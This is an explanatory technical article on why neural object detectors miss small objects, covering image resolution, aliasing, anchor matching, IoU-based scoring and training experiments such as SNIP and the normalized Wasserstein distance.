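# Image resolution and missed small objects in object detectors

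## Image resolution, object size and how detectors are scored

An object detector is a program that finds objects in a digital image and gives each one a rectangle around it (the bounding box), a class such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence between 0 and 1, which the program uses to rank its detections. Nearly all detectors in use today are neural networks trained on photographs with hand-drawn boxes. Robots use detectors to locate tools, cars to brake for pedestrians, and drones and satellites to count objects on the ground. In all of these settings, detectors miss objects that cover few pixels more often than they miss large ones. Low image resolution is an obvious possible cause, but "resolution" can mean several things, and they don't all affect a detector in the same way.

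### From the lens to the list of boxes

A camera's lens projects the scene onto a sensor, which samples the light on a grid of cells. The camera's electronics turn the samples into a colour image, usually reduce noise and often compress the result. The native resolution is the width and height in pixels of the image the camera delivers, for example 1,920 × 1,080.

Most detectors need images of fixed dimensions, called the input size, and resize every image to it. Most models in the popular YOLO family do this automatically by bilinear interpolation, according to *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026), a comparison of several YOLO generations. In its plain form, bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, so a threefold reduction in width and height leaves most of the native pixels unused. The study instead used area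 interpolation, which averages all the old pixels that fall under the new one.

The network then turns the resized image into coarser grids of numbers. A grid's stride is the spacing between its cells, measured in input pixels. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector with strides of 8, 16 and 32, so a 640 × 640 input becomes 80 × 80 cells on the finest grid and 20 × 20 on the coarsest. The network predicts candidate boxes from these grids. Software then drops boxes whose confidence is below a threshold the operator has chosen, and in many designs it also removes duplicates.

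The input size is a compromise between accuracy and speed, because doubling the side of the image quadruples the number of cells. *RF-DETR* (2025), which presents a family of fast detectors, optimises input size along with other design settings. Its search covered 6,468 configurations and 11 input resolutions. A detector's input size therefore depends at least as much on the available computing power as on the camera.

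### Three changes that share one name

People use "lower resolution" to describe three different changes. Switching a camera to a mode with fewer pixels removes detail and makes an object smaller in the native image. Choosing a smaller network input leaves the native image unchanged, but an object loses detail and size when the image is scaled down for the network. Blur from dirt or poor focus removes detail without changing an object's size or the image's pixel count.

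Pixel count alone is a poor guide to image quality. For *Pedestrian Detection*, a study from before neural networks were dominant in the field, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues recorded street video at 640 × 480 pixels from a moving car. They noted that the frames were of lower quality than still photographs with a similar pixel count.

### A person at 50 metres

The number of pixels that an object covers in the native image follows from the geometry of a pinhole camera:

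object height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one sensor pixel. Dollár and colleagues used a 7.5 mm lens on a sensor with pixels 7.5 micrometres wide, which gives a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Doubling an object's distance from the camera halves its height in pixels and quarters its area.

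With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and 50 m away appears 1,000 × 1.7 ÷ 50 = 34 pixels high in the native image. If that image is 1,920 pixels wide and is resized to 640 for the network, the person's height shrinks by a factor of three, to about 11 pixels.

If the camera switches to a mode that delivers 960 pixels across the same field of view, each pixel covers twice as much of the scene. The focal length falls to 500 pixels, and the person is 17 pixels high in the native image. The resizing step now divides by 1.5 instead of 3, so the person is still 11 pixels high when the image reaches the network. But in a system that feeds native pixels to the network without resizing, the person shrinks from 34 pixels to 17.

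| Native image width | Network input width | Person's height in native image | Person's height in network input | Smallest height at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 | 640 | 34 | 11 | 11 |
| 960 | 640 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,920 | 1,920 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 960 | 960 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 960 | 1,920 | 17 | 34 | 17 |

The person's smallest height in pixels at any stage roughly limits how much detail can reach the detector. With a 640-pixel input, that height is 11 pixels for either camera mode, so halving the camera's resolution should make little difference to that system, provided the resizing averages the pixels properly. When a 960-pixel camera image is enlarged to fit a 1,920-pixel input, interpolation restores the person's height to 34 pixels but recovers none of the lost detail.

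Shrinking an image also shrinks any blur in it. A blur that spreads each point over three native pixels seriously harms a system that works at 1,920 pixels, but does almost no harm to one that first averages those three pixels into one. Test results therefore depend on whether blur is added before or after resizing. Niżeniec and colleagues added noise and blur at the original resolution, before any resizing, because real degradation usually happens there. A five-pixel blur on a 1,920-pixel image is less than two pixels wide after the image is resized to 640 pixels. Applying the same five-pixel blur after resizing would smear nearly half the height of the person at 50 m and simulate a much worse camera than intended.

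For objects of any shape, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIN*, a method for deciding which parts of an image deserve a closer look, express size as the square root of the box's area and convert it from the native image to the network input:

size in input = √(box area × input width × input height ÷ (native width × native height))

Pedestrians in the street video of Dollár and colleagues are on average about 0.41 times as wide as they are high. A box 34 pixels high is therefore about 14 pixels wide, and its size, measured as the square root of its area, is about 22 pixels in the native image. Reducing the image from 1,920 × 1,080 to 640 × 360 pixels shrinks that to about 7 pixels.

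A pedestrian's height in pixels also indicates how soon a car would reach them. For a person 1.8 m tall and a car at 55 km/h, Dollár and colleagues calculated that a pedestrian 80 pixels high is 1.5 seconds away and one 30 pixels high is 4 seconds away. Most of the useful warning time in their set-up lay between those two heights, as did 69% of the pedestrians they recorded. Below 30 pixels, even the people who labelled the video had trouble identifying pedestrians reliably. These heights are measured in the native image, so a detector that shrinks its input has fewer pixels per pedestrian.

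### How to score a detector

A program scores a detector by comparing the detector's boxes with ones that people have drawn. It measures agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by their combined area, counting the shared part once. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are each 100 × 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Generalized Small Object Detection* that the same error in pixels lowers the IoU of a small box far more.

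An object counts as found when a box of the right class overlaps it with an IoU of at least a set value, commonly 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds at a given confidence threshold, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. In an image of ten people, for example, a detector might return eight boxes at a threshold of 0.3, six of them correct, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%. If it returns twenty boxes at a threshold of 0.05, nine of them correct, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 45%.

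Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. According to the survey *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022), the scorer varies the confidence threshold and averages the precision across levels of recall for each class. The dominant benchmark is COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Its main score also averages over the classes and over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. AP50 is the score at an IoU threshold of 0.50 alone. Many papers write mAP for the mean over classes, which COCO calls AP.

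AP is better for comparing detectors than for measuring what a working system misses, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If a degraded camera cut every confidence in half, AP would not change, but a system with its threshold fixed at 0.3 would lose every object that it used to score between 0.3 and 0.6. COCO's average recall does not measure this loss either, because it allows a fixed number of boxes per image, up to 100, however low their confidence. Recall at a threshold that a working system might use is more informative, but most published results are given as AP. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) includes comparisons of recall at a fixed threshold, counting an object as found only if a box of the right class has a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.5.

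### Small, medium and large

COCO also reports AP by object size. An object is small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels, large if its area is above 96 × 96, and medium in between. *Augmentation for small object detection* (2019) reports that 41.43% of COCO's objects are small, but that they make up only 1.23% of the total object area. COCO's own rules, as reposted in *COCO detection evaluation metric*, measure area by counting the pixels inside the object's outline, while *Robust Onion* (2026) describes the size classes by the area of the bounding box.

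Based on box area and the average proportions of a pedestrian, a standing person falls into COCO's small class up to a height of about 50 pixels and into its medium class up to about 150. In the street video of Dollár and colleagues, filmed from a car, the median pedestrian was 48 pixels high, so roughly half of the pedestrians would count as small.

These areas are measured in the original image, even if the network receives a resized copy. This makes little difference for COCO, because most of its photographs are about 640 pixels on the longer side and many detectors use an input size of 640. It matters a great deal for a 1,920-pixel driving camera. When its images are resized to 640 pixels, an object of 96 × 96 pixels, on the border between medium and large, shrinks to 32 × 32. *Robust Onion* keeps the official size classes even for images that it has pixelated, a convention that is awkward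 in tests of resolution.

The gap between the classes is wide, and current detectors have not closed it. These are COCO validation scores from a table that Feng and colleagues compiled, with the figures for the rival detectors taken from those detectors' own sources:

| Detector | AP, all sizes | AP, small | AP, medium | AP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-X | 59.4 | 42.1 | 64.6 | 76.4 |
| RF-DETR-X | 58.6 | 40.3 | 63.9 | 76.2 |
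| YOLO26-X | 56.9 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| GTR-S | 53.6 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 70.2 |
| YOLO26-S | 47.8 | 29.1 | 52.5 | 64.3 |

The X models are the largest in their families, and the S models are the smallest in the table. In every row, the model scores 31 to 36 points higher on large objects than on small ones, so a bigger network raises both scores but leaves the gap about the same.

The gap between detectors' scores on small and large objects has causes besides missing pixels. Small objects in photographs also tend to be distant and half-hidden, and the IoU requirement is harder to meet for them. Training matters too. Feng and colleagues trained GTR-S with and without pretraining on a second photo collection, Objects365. Pretraining raised its AP on small objects from 31.1 to 36.4 and left its AP on large objects at 70.2. The test images and input size were the same in both cases, so the pixels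 must have held information about small objects that the network failed to use without pretraining.

### Detail loss and the size effect

A detector may miss a person who is 11 pixels high in its input because of detail loss or the size effect. In detail loss, the camera or the shrinking of the image has removed the information that would distinguish a person from a post. Later processing cannot recover it, so the remedy is a better camera, or a larger input if the native image still holds the detail. In the size effect, enough information survives, but the network handles the person badly because they occupy so few input pixels, perhaps because it was trained mostly on larger objects. Enlarging the input without adding detail might be enough to fix this, as might retraining the network.

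Most experiments on resolution change both the detail in an image and the size of its objects in pixels. *Detecting Small Space Objects for Space Situational Awareness with Collaborative Edge AI* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a compact YOLO model detected small objects in space with an mAP50 of 69.47% at an input of 3,840 pixels, 29.16% at 1,920 and 6.28% at 640. The paper suggests that shrinking the images removed important visual details, and it probably did. But an object 12 pixels wide at the largest input is only 2 pixels wide at the smallest, and a network that handles tiny patterns badly could show the same drop. These results don't show how much of the loss is due to each cause.

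An experiment that enlarged images hints that the size effect is real. *Any-scale Object Detection using Arbitrary-scaled Images* (2026) started from DETR, an older detector, and enlarged image regions with super-resolution, in which a trained network fills in plausible detail. AP on small objects rose from 11.6 to 19.0 without any new information from the camera, while AP on large objects barely changed, from 47.4 to 47.3. This is only a hint because the method also fine-tuned the detector to look for objects of one fixed height, and because the added detail may help in ways that larger size alone does not.

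A cleaner comparison needs three versions of the same picture. In the first, the original, the person is sharp and 34 pixels high. For the second, the experimenter shrinks the picture until the person is 11 pixels high, then enlarges it until the person is 34 pixels high again but blurred. The third is the shrunken picture, with the person still 11 pixels high. Any drop in detection from the first version to the second is due to lost detail, and any further drop from the second to the third is due to the person's smaller size.

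## Why small objects are hard to detect: the theoretical reasons

There are theoretical reasons to expect both detail loss and the size effect. Detail loss follows from limits on what a grid of pixels can represent and what later processing can recover. The size effect follows from how coarse a detector's internal grids are, how it matches boxes to objects, and which object sizes its training images contain.

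### Sampling and aliasing

A row of pixels can represent a striped pattern only if each pair of light and dark stripes spans at least two pixels. Engineers call this the Nyquist limit. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) gives the general form: the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal.

The person at 50 metres is close to this limit. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a leg 15 cm wide covers 3 native pixels, and two such legs with an equal gap between them make a pattern that repeats every 6 pixels. Shrinking the image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide makes the pattern repeat every 2 pixels. At 70 metres, it would repeat every 1.4 pixels in the shrunken image, and the two legs would merge in the network input.

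Detail beyond the limit can also turn into a false pattern, an effect called aliasing. For example, if a program shrinks an image threefold by keeping every third pixel, a fence whose slats repeat every 4 native pixels will appear to repeat every 4 new pixels. That equals 12 native pixels, so the pattern is three times too coarse. Plain bilinear interpolation usually has the same effect at that ratio. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives a two-dimensional example, in which diagonal stripes sampled on a 16 × 16 grid appear to slant the opposite way.

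The standard protection is a low-pass filter, such as area interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels before the program discards any. Averaging the fence three pixels at a time would cut the contrast of the false slats to about a third, but the real slats are lost with or without the filter. Enlarging the small image afterwards can't restore the real slats or remove the false ones, so both are detail loss.

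The same limit applies inside a network, which halves its grid several times between the input and stride 32. When a layer halves the grid, the shortest repeating pattern it can preserve is four input cells long. *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) derives this figure but notes that it can be too strict for layers that use larger filters and add channels (the separate numbers that each cell holds). Extra channels can hold fine detail. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that redundant channels helped networks distinguish frequencies. They also found aliasing in the intermediate layers of an image classifier that could in principle have learned filters to prevent it.

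Aliasing should affect small objects most, since the features that distinguish them are only a few pixels wide. Ning and Spratling (2023), in *The Importance of Anti-Aliasing in Tiny Object Detection*, tested remedies on datasets such as TinyPerson, whose seaside images show people about 18 pixels in size. Adding a Gaussian blur before each halving of the grid had worked well in image classification but looked unpromising here, probably because the blur erased the features along with the aliasing. Wavelet pooling worked better. It splits a grid into a smooth part and several fine-detail parts, then builds the half-size grid from the smooth part alone. It also discards fine detail, so its benefit presumably comes from keeping false patterns out of what remains.

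Aliasing inside the network contributes to the difficulty of detecting small objects. If the same object appears at twice the size in the input, its edges and stripes are twice as coarse in pixels, so the network can halve the resolution one more time before aliasing distorts them.

### What processing cannot recover

An enlarging program followed by a detector is itself a detector that takes the small image as input. The best possible detector for small images is at least as good as any such combination by AP, recall or any other score, so enlarging an image first cannot improve on that detector.

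Information theory has a general version, the data processing inequality. If y is the class of an object, x its image and z anything computed from x alone, then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, include a proof of the matching result for accuracy with two classes: no processing lowers the error of the optimal classifier, the one that always picks the more probable class given the true probabilities.

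Real classifiers have to estimate those probabilities from limited data, and Turgeman and Tirer show that processing can then help. In their model, each example is a list of d numbers, and each class forms a round cloud of examples. The classifier computes the average of N training examples per class and assigns a new example to the nearer average. For large d, its error is approximately

error ≈ Q(√S ÷ √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)))

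Here S measures how well separated the classes are, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The processing step reduces d while leaving S unchanged. With S = 4 and 100 training examples per class, the formula gives an error of 9.2% for d = 1,000 and 3.0% for d = 100. Unlimited training data would give 2.3% in either case. The step lowers the error without adding information, because it removes numbers unrelated to the class, whose random variation causes errors when a classifier is trained on few examples.

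Enlarging an image increases the number of values in it, so this model doesn't explain why enlargement would help a detector. Turgeman and Tirer mention a more relevant case only in passing, because they find it unsurprising. When a trained classifier's test data differ from its training data, any processing that narrows the difference should improve accuracy. Enlarging an 11-pixel person to 34 pixels does this for a detector that learned mostly from people of about 34 pixels.

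If interpolation improves a detector's results, the detector was failing to use detail already present in the small image. The improvement doesn't identify the cause of the failure, because enlargement simultaneously changes the number of cells, the box matching and how familiar the object's size is to the detector. Super-resolution is harder to interpret because the enlarging network also brings in knowledge from its own training images about what objects usually look like, which adds no evidence about the actual scene.

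For degraded sensors, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, a study of how to choose pretrained models for robots and vehicles, prove a stronger result. They use the statistician David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, published in 1953, which ranks two sources of evidence by the decisions they make possible. Suppose a random process M can turn the original camera's image into the degraded one, for instance by blurring it and adding noise. Take any decision rule that works on degraded images. A system with the original image can apply M itself and then follow the same rule, with exactly the same expected loss. Every result within reach of the degraded camera is therefore within reach of the original too, and so

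R\*(degraded) ≥ R\*(original)

where R\* is the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve. The two sides are equal only if some optimal rule can do without everything that M removed. Blur might make no difference to the detection of a lorry ten metres away and a large difference to that of a pedestrian at 70 metres.

The proof covers fine-tuning on any number of images from the degraded camera, as well as every form of post-processing. It also extends to systems that act repeatedly over time. Retraining may still improve a detector after a camera fault by adapting it to blur or smaller objects, but it can't take the detector past R\*(degraded).

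The result holds only if one image is a degraded copy of the other, with the same delay. A low-resolution camera mode doesn't always meet this condition. Some modes merge neighbouring sensor cells and produce less noise in the dark. Neither image can then be computed from the other, so the proof does not rank them. Huang and colleagues add that a system with memory may use one video frame to recover information lost in another, and that a model can infer some missing information from what remains. They conclude that only experiments can establish how much a degraded sensor harms performance in practice.

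### Objects smaller than a cell

An object of 16 × 16 input pixels covers a quarter of one cell at stride 32 and four cells at stride 8. The distant person in the 640-pixel input, 11 pixels high and about 5 wide, covers less than one cell even at stride 8.

A detector can still find such objects, because each cell holds many numbers and these depend on a region much wider than the cell. But the numbers have to describe the object and its surroundings together, and the surroundings take up most of the region. Early layers can also weaken a small object's signal. Singh and Davis (2017), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, pointed out that classification networks of the time began by halving the resolution twice in quick succession, which could remove most of that signal.

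Because a detector's stride is fixed, enlarging the input image should affect how well it detects objects, even if this adds no detail. Doubling the image's width and height spreads the same object over four times as many feature-map cells.

Detectors usually address this with a feature pyramid, in which the network predicts boxes from several grids, using the finest for small objects. Fine grids come from early layers, which have done little processing and hold simple features such as edges. A feature pyramid network therefore passes information from the coarse grids back down to the fine ones. With a 640-pixel input and strides of 8, 16 and 32, the grids have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells. Adding a grid at stride 4 would add 25,600 cells, raising the total from 8,400 to 34,000. Designers of drone detectors often accept the extra computation, according to *Small Object Detection in Drone Aerial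 Imagery with LAF-YOLOv10* (2026). The paper also cites QueryDet, which saves computation by processing the fine grid only at selected places.

Feature pyramids don't fully solve the problem. Singh and Davis argued that the coarse grids add little to the detection of a 25-pixel object, even when the image is enlarged so that the object spans 50 pixels, because the network learned its high-level features from images 224 pixels wide. Ning and Spratling cite 2021 work that found that the links from coarse to fine grids can harm the detection of tiny objects.

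Another approach changes how the network halves the grid. Sunkara and Luo (2022) proposed SPD-Conv in *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling*. It consists of a "space-to-depth" step followed by a convolution. The space-to-depth step splits a grid into four smaller ones, each taking every second cell along each row and column from a different starting position, and stacks them as extra channels. An 80 × 80 grid with 64 channels becomes a 40 × 40 grid with 256 channels, and no values are lost. A convolution that moves one cell at a time then reduces the number of channels. This convolution can still lose detail, but training determines which detail it keeps.

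Sunkara and Luo replaced all seven strided layers in YOLOv5, a widely used detector of the time. On COCO's validation images the changes were:

| YOLOv5 model | AP, small objects | AP, all sizes | Parameters (millions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 14.1 → 16.0 | 28.0 → 31.0 | 1.9 → 2.2 | 6.3 → 7.3 |
| Small | 21.1 → 23.5 | 37.4 → 40.0 | 7.2 → 8.7 | 6.4 → 7.3 |
| Medium | 27.9 → 30.3 | 45.4 → 46.5 | 21.2 → 24.6 | 8.2 → 8.4 |
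| Large | 31.8 → 32.4 | 49.0 → 48.5 | 46.5 → 52.7 | 10.1 → 10.3 |

Scores on small objects rose by about 2 points in the three smaller models and by 0.6 in the large one, whose overall score fell. The altered models also have 13 to 21% more parameters, which may account for part of the gain. A 3 × 3 filter that moves two cells at a time still covers every cell, so strided convolution loses information by squeezing the result into too few numbers rather than by skipping pixels.

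### Matching boxes to objects

Simple geometry explains why the same error costs a small box more IoU than a large one. If two square boxes have sides of s pixels and one lies d pixels to the right of and d pixels below the other, they share a square of side s − d. So

IoU = (s − d)² ÷ (2s² − (s − d)²)

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, compare a 6-pixel box with a 36-pixel box:

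| Side of box | IoU after a shift of 1 pixel | IoU after a shift of 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 25 ÷ 47 = 0.53 | 4 ÷ 68 = 0.06 |
| 36 pixels | 1,225 ÷ 1,367 = 0.90 | 1,024 ÷ 1,568 = 0.65 |

In tests, this lowers scores on small objects even when the detector has found them. An IoU of 0.5 allows a diagonal shift of 18% of the box's side, which is 1.1 pixels for the small box and 6.6 for the large one. At 0.95, the strictest threshold in COCO's main score, the small box may be off by only 0.08 pixels. Nobody can draw the reference boxes that precisely. Some of the gap between AP on small and large objects therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a user who only needs to know that a pedestrian is present can ignore that part.

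The effect on training is more serious. Many detectors start from anchors, which are reference boxes or points spaced at fixed intervals on the grid, and a matching rule assigns anchors to the objects they should learn to predict. In Faster R-CNN, an older detector, an anchor normally counts as a positive example if its IoU with an object exceeds 0.7 and as background if its IoU with every object is below 0.3. The nearest anchor may be several pixels off, which can be enough to prevent a match with a small object. Wang and colleagues counted the matches in AI-TOD, a collection of aerial images whose objects average 12.8 pixels in size. Each object had 0.72 positive anchors on average, so at least 28% of the objects had none. The detector may even be trained to treat anchors around such an object as background.

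Their remedy, the normalized Wasserstein distance (NWD), gives partial credit to boxes that barely overlap or don't overlap at all. It represents each box as a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the box, with standard deviations of half the box's width and height. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one curve must move and stretch to become the other. For upright boxes it reduces to

W² = (difference in x)² + (difference in y)² + (difference in width ÷ 2)² + (difference in height ÷ 2)²

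NWD = exp(−W ÷ C)

where x and y are the coordinates of the box's centre, and C is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to the average object size in the dataset. With C = 12.8, a diagonal shift of 1 pixel gives an NWD of 0.90 and a shift of 4 pixels gives 0.64, whether the boxes are 6 pixels wide or 36.

Matching with NWD raised the average number of positive anchors per object to 1.05. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions for the second stage to classify, this change alone raised AP on AI-TOD from 11.1 to 17.3. When Wang and colleagues also used NWD in that stage's duplicate removal and training loss, AP reached 17.8. AP rose from 7.2 to 17.0 for objects of 8 to 16 pixels, but only from 33.6 to 34.3 for objects of 32 to 64 pixels. The images were the same, so the original detector had missed many objects whose pixels held enough information to find them. ATSS, a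 detector that already adapted its matching threshold to each object, gained only 0.7 points.

NWD can give a fairly high score to a box that barely overlaps the object. For example, a 6-pixel box that is 4 pixels off in both directions scores 0.64, not far below the threshold for a positive example. The score also depends on C, a constant measured in pixels, so a value chosen for one dataset may not suit another dataset or input size. *CEM-FBGTinyDet* (2025) lists several alternatives, including Dot Distance, which compares the centres of boxes, and RFLA, which compares an object with the region of the image that influences an anchor.

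Recent YOLO models use points as anchors, but small objects can still go unmatched. Only cells whose centres lie inside an object's box can match it (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*), and a box smaller than the finest stride may contain no centre. If that stride is 8 pixels, a randomly placed 6-pixel square box has a (6 ÷ 8)², or 56%, chance of containing a centre on the finest grid, so 44% of such boxes contain none. Some of these contain a centre from the grids at strides 16 and 32, but about a third of all 6-pixel boxes still match nothing. Random shifts and scaling during training may give the same object a match on another pass.

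For the matching step only, YOLO26 replaces any box side shorter than the finest stride with a fixed length, by default the second-finest stride. A 6-pixel box then counts as 16 pixels wide and covers about four cell centres at stride 8, while the network still learns to predict the true 6-pixel box. Other details of matching also affect results. *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) reports an AP of 17.6 on very tiny objects when an extra training signal treated whole boxes as positive, and 18.9 when the signal was restricted to an ellipse inside each box, which leaves out background in the corners.

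Enlarging an image should make small objects easier to match to anchors, because anchor spacing is fixed in input pixels. With anchor centres 8 pixels apart, a 6-pixel box may contain none, but doubling it to 12 pixels guarantees that it contains at least one, even though this adds no detail. Location errors caused by blur grow with the image, so enlarging it leaves the IoU unchanged.

### Tolerance of size has to be learned

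A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If a bicycle moves to the right, the filter's response moves with it, so what the network learns about bicycles in one place carries over to others. Strides greater than one make this match between input and response inexact, and *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* notes that a tiny shift of the input can drastically change a network's output, partly because of aliasing.

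Convolution does not automatically recognise the same object at different sizes. A 3 × 3 pixel filter may cover the whole wheel of a distant bicycle but only a piece of the tyre on a nearby one. The network needs different filters, or different combinations of them, to recognise the two bicycles, and it learns these only if the training images show bicycles at both sizes. Singh and Davis found that convolutional networks were not robust to changes in scale, and they designed a training method, SNIP, based on that finding.

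The result is scale mismatch, which also contributes to the size effect. Larger inputs reduce the problems caused by stride and anchor spacing, but they reduce scale mismatch only when they bring objects closer to the sizes common in the training data. Enlarging an image can therefore help with its small objects while making its large ones harder to recognise.

Transformer detectors use attention, in which each part of the image draws on information from other parts, with weights that the network computes from the image. Since DETR, the first of these detectors, they have typically produced a fixed number of candidate boxes and matched each object to exactly one of them during training, as Jocher and colleagues describe, so every object has a match, however small. But attention has no built-in tolerance of differences in object size either, and transformers also reduce the image to coarser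 grids. *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* includes transformers in its warning about aliasing.

The original DETR was weak on small objects. In a comparison in Sunkara and Luo, it has the same overall AP on COCO as a version of Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid, 42.0, but its AP on small objects is 20.5, against 26.6 for Faster R-CNN. Later designs have narrowed this gap but not closed it. In the COCO scores given earlier, RF-DETR-X, a recent transformer detector, scores 3.5 points higher than YOLO26-X on large objects but 1.0 point lower on small ones. On aerial images, *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2025) shows Co-DETR, another transformer detector, missing many tiny vehicles, although these are selected scenes in a paper promoting a rival method.

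### No formula for the smallest detectable object

None of these arguments gives the size in pixels at which a given detector fails. The Nyquist limit applies to stripes, and recognising a person may take more detail than separating two legs, or less if the surroundings help, such as when the person is on a zebra crossing. Blackwell's comparison shows which of two cameras is at least as good as the other, but the difference may be zero. Stride and anchor spacing give numbers, such as 8 pixels, but a smaller object can still influence many channels and may match an anchor by chance.

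Training can also change the point at which a detector fails while the geometry stays the same, as pretraining did for GTR-S. Finding that point for a particular detector requires testing it while varying object size and level of detail separately.

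## Experiments that change the training and test resolution

Most experiments on resolution change a detector's input size during training, testing or both. Increasing the input size up to the image's native size keeps more of the camera's detail and makes objects larger in pixels, but increasing it further only spreads the same detail over more pixels.

| Where the input size changes | Detail in the test input | Object size in the test input | Training |
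|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only, up to the native size | varies | varies | fixed |
| Testing only, beyond the native size | fixed | varies | fixed |
| Training only | fixed | fixed | varies |
| Training and testing, up to the native size | varies | varies | varies |
| Training and testing, beyond the native size | fixed | varies | varies |

An experiment in which all three vary can show which input size works best for a particular detector and dataset, but not why.

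### Small photographs and three classifiers

Singh and Davis began their 2017 study with image classification, in which a network names the main object in a photograph without locating it. They shrank photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to between 48 and 128 pixels on each side, then enlarged them to 224 pixels. They tested ResNet-101, a standard network trained on sharp 224-pixel photographs, on these blurred copies. Accuracy fell further the more they had shrunk the photographs. The objects stayed the same size in the network input, so the size effect can't explain the drop. It must come from detail loss, the network's lack of training on blurred images, or both.

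Singh and Davis then compared this network with two others, using images of 48 and 96 pixels. The first was a version of ResNet-101 built for small images, which they trained and tested on the shrunken photographs without enlarging them. For 48-pixel images, its first layer moved one pixel at a time instead of two, so that it lost less detail. The second was the original network after fine-tuning on blurred, enlarged photographs. The network built for small images did much better than the original, and the fine-tuned network did best. The study presents these results in graphs, without exact figures.

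All three networks received the same information, because enlarging a 48-pixel image adds none. The original and fine-tuned networks also had the same design and the same object sizes, so they differed only in training. Part of the original network's loss of accuracy was therefore avoidable, and came from unfamiliar blur rather than missing detail.

The comparison between the fine-tuned network and the one built for small images is harder to interpret, because object size, first-layer design and earlier training on sharp photographs all differed. Singh and Davis credit the earlier training. They argue that filters learned from sharp, large objects are also useful for blurred ones, so enlarging a small image is better than building a special network for it. That is sound practical advice, but it doesn't show that larger objects are inherently easier to recognise. Training a fourth network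 from scratch on only the enlarged images would have separated the effect of size from that of earlier training.

### Training a detector at 800 and 1,400 pixels

Singh and Davis tested detection on COCO, whose photographs are typically 480 × 640 pixels. They trained a version of the R-FCN detector in five ways and measured its AP on small objects. Three of the training runs used photographs at a single size, either 800 or 1,400 pixels on the shorter side, and the other two used mixed sizes. All five resulting detectors classified regions proposed by the same separate detector. They were also tested on the same photographs, enlarged to 1,400 × 2,000 pixels, so detail and object size at test were fixed and only training varied.

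| Training images (shorter side) | Objects used in training | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 pixels | only those under 80 pixels in the native image | 16.4 |
| Mixed sizes | all | 19.5 |
| 800 pixels | all | 19.6 |
| 1,400 pixels | all | 19.9 |
| Mixed sizes, SNIP | those within a size range set for each input size | 21.4 |

An object 32 pixels wide in the native image is about 93 pixels wide when the image is resized to 1,400 pixels for testing, but only about 53 pixels wide when it is resized to 800 pixels for training. Training at 1,400 pixels removes this mismatch, but it raised AP by only 0.3.

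Singh and Davis attribute the small gain to the larger objects, which enlargement makes too big for the network to classify well. A person 300 pixels high in the native image becomes 875 pixels high, and learning from such examples offsets the benefit for small objects. Another likely reason is that training at 800 pixels already included objects of the right size. An object 56 pixels wide in the native image is 93 pixels wide at that input size, so the network had already learned about 93-pixel objects from medium-sized ones, although these were sharper than enlarged small objects.

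When Singh and Davis ignored all objects above 80 pixels in training, about 30% of the total, AP fell to 16.4, so oversized objects were not the only problem. They attribute the drop to lost variety, because the larger objects included many appearances and poses that the small ones did not. Training on a random mixture of input sizes kept the variety but brought back the extreme object sizes, and gave about the same AP as training at 800 pixels.

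SNIP, short for Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids, keeps the variety while restricting the sizes. An image pyramid is a set of copies of one image at different sizes. At each input size, the network learns only from objects within a set range, which Singh and Davis chose to keep objects near the 224-pixel scale of the network's original training images. For a typical COCO photograph, the ranges work out as follows:

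| Input size (shorter side) | Enlargement | Size in native image of objects used | Size in network input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 pixels | 1.0 times | 120 pixels and above | 120 pixels and above |
| 800 pixels | 1.7 times | 40 to 160 pixels | 67 to 267 pixels |
| 1,400 pixels | 2.9 times | up to 80 pixels | up to 233 pixels |

A 60-pixel object contributes to training at 800 and 1,400 pixels, but not at 480. A 20-pixel object contributes only at 1,400 pixels, where it is 58 pixels wide. Objects outside the size range for a copy stay in the image, but training ignores them. The region proposal stage also skips anchors that overlap an ignored object with an IoU above 0.3, so that the network doesn't learn to treat the object as background. At test time, the detector runs on all three copies of an image, discards boxes whose size is out of range for that copy and merges the rest.

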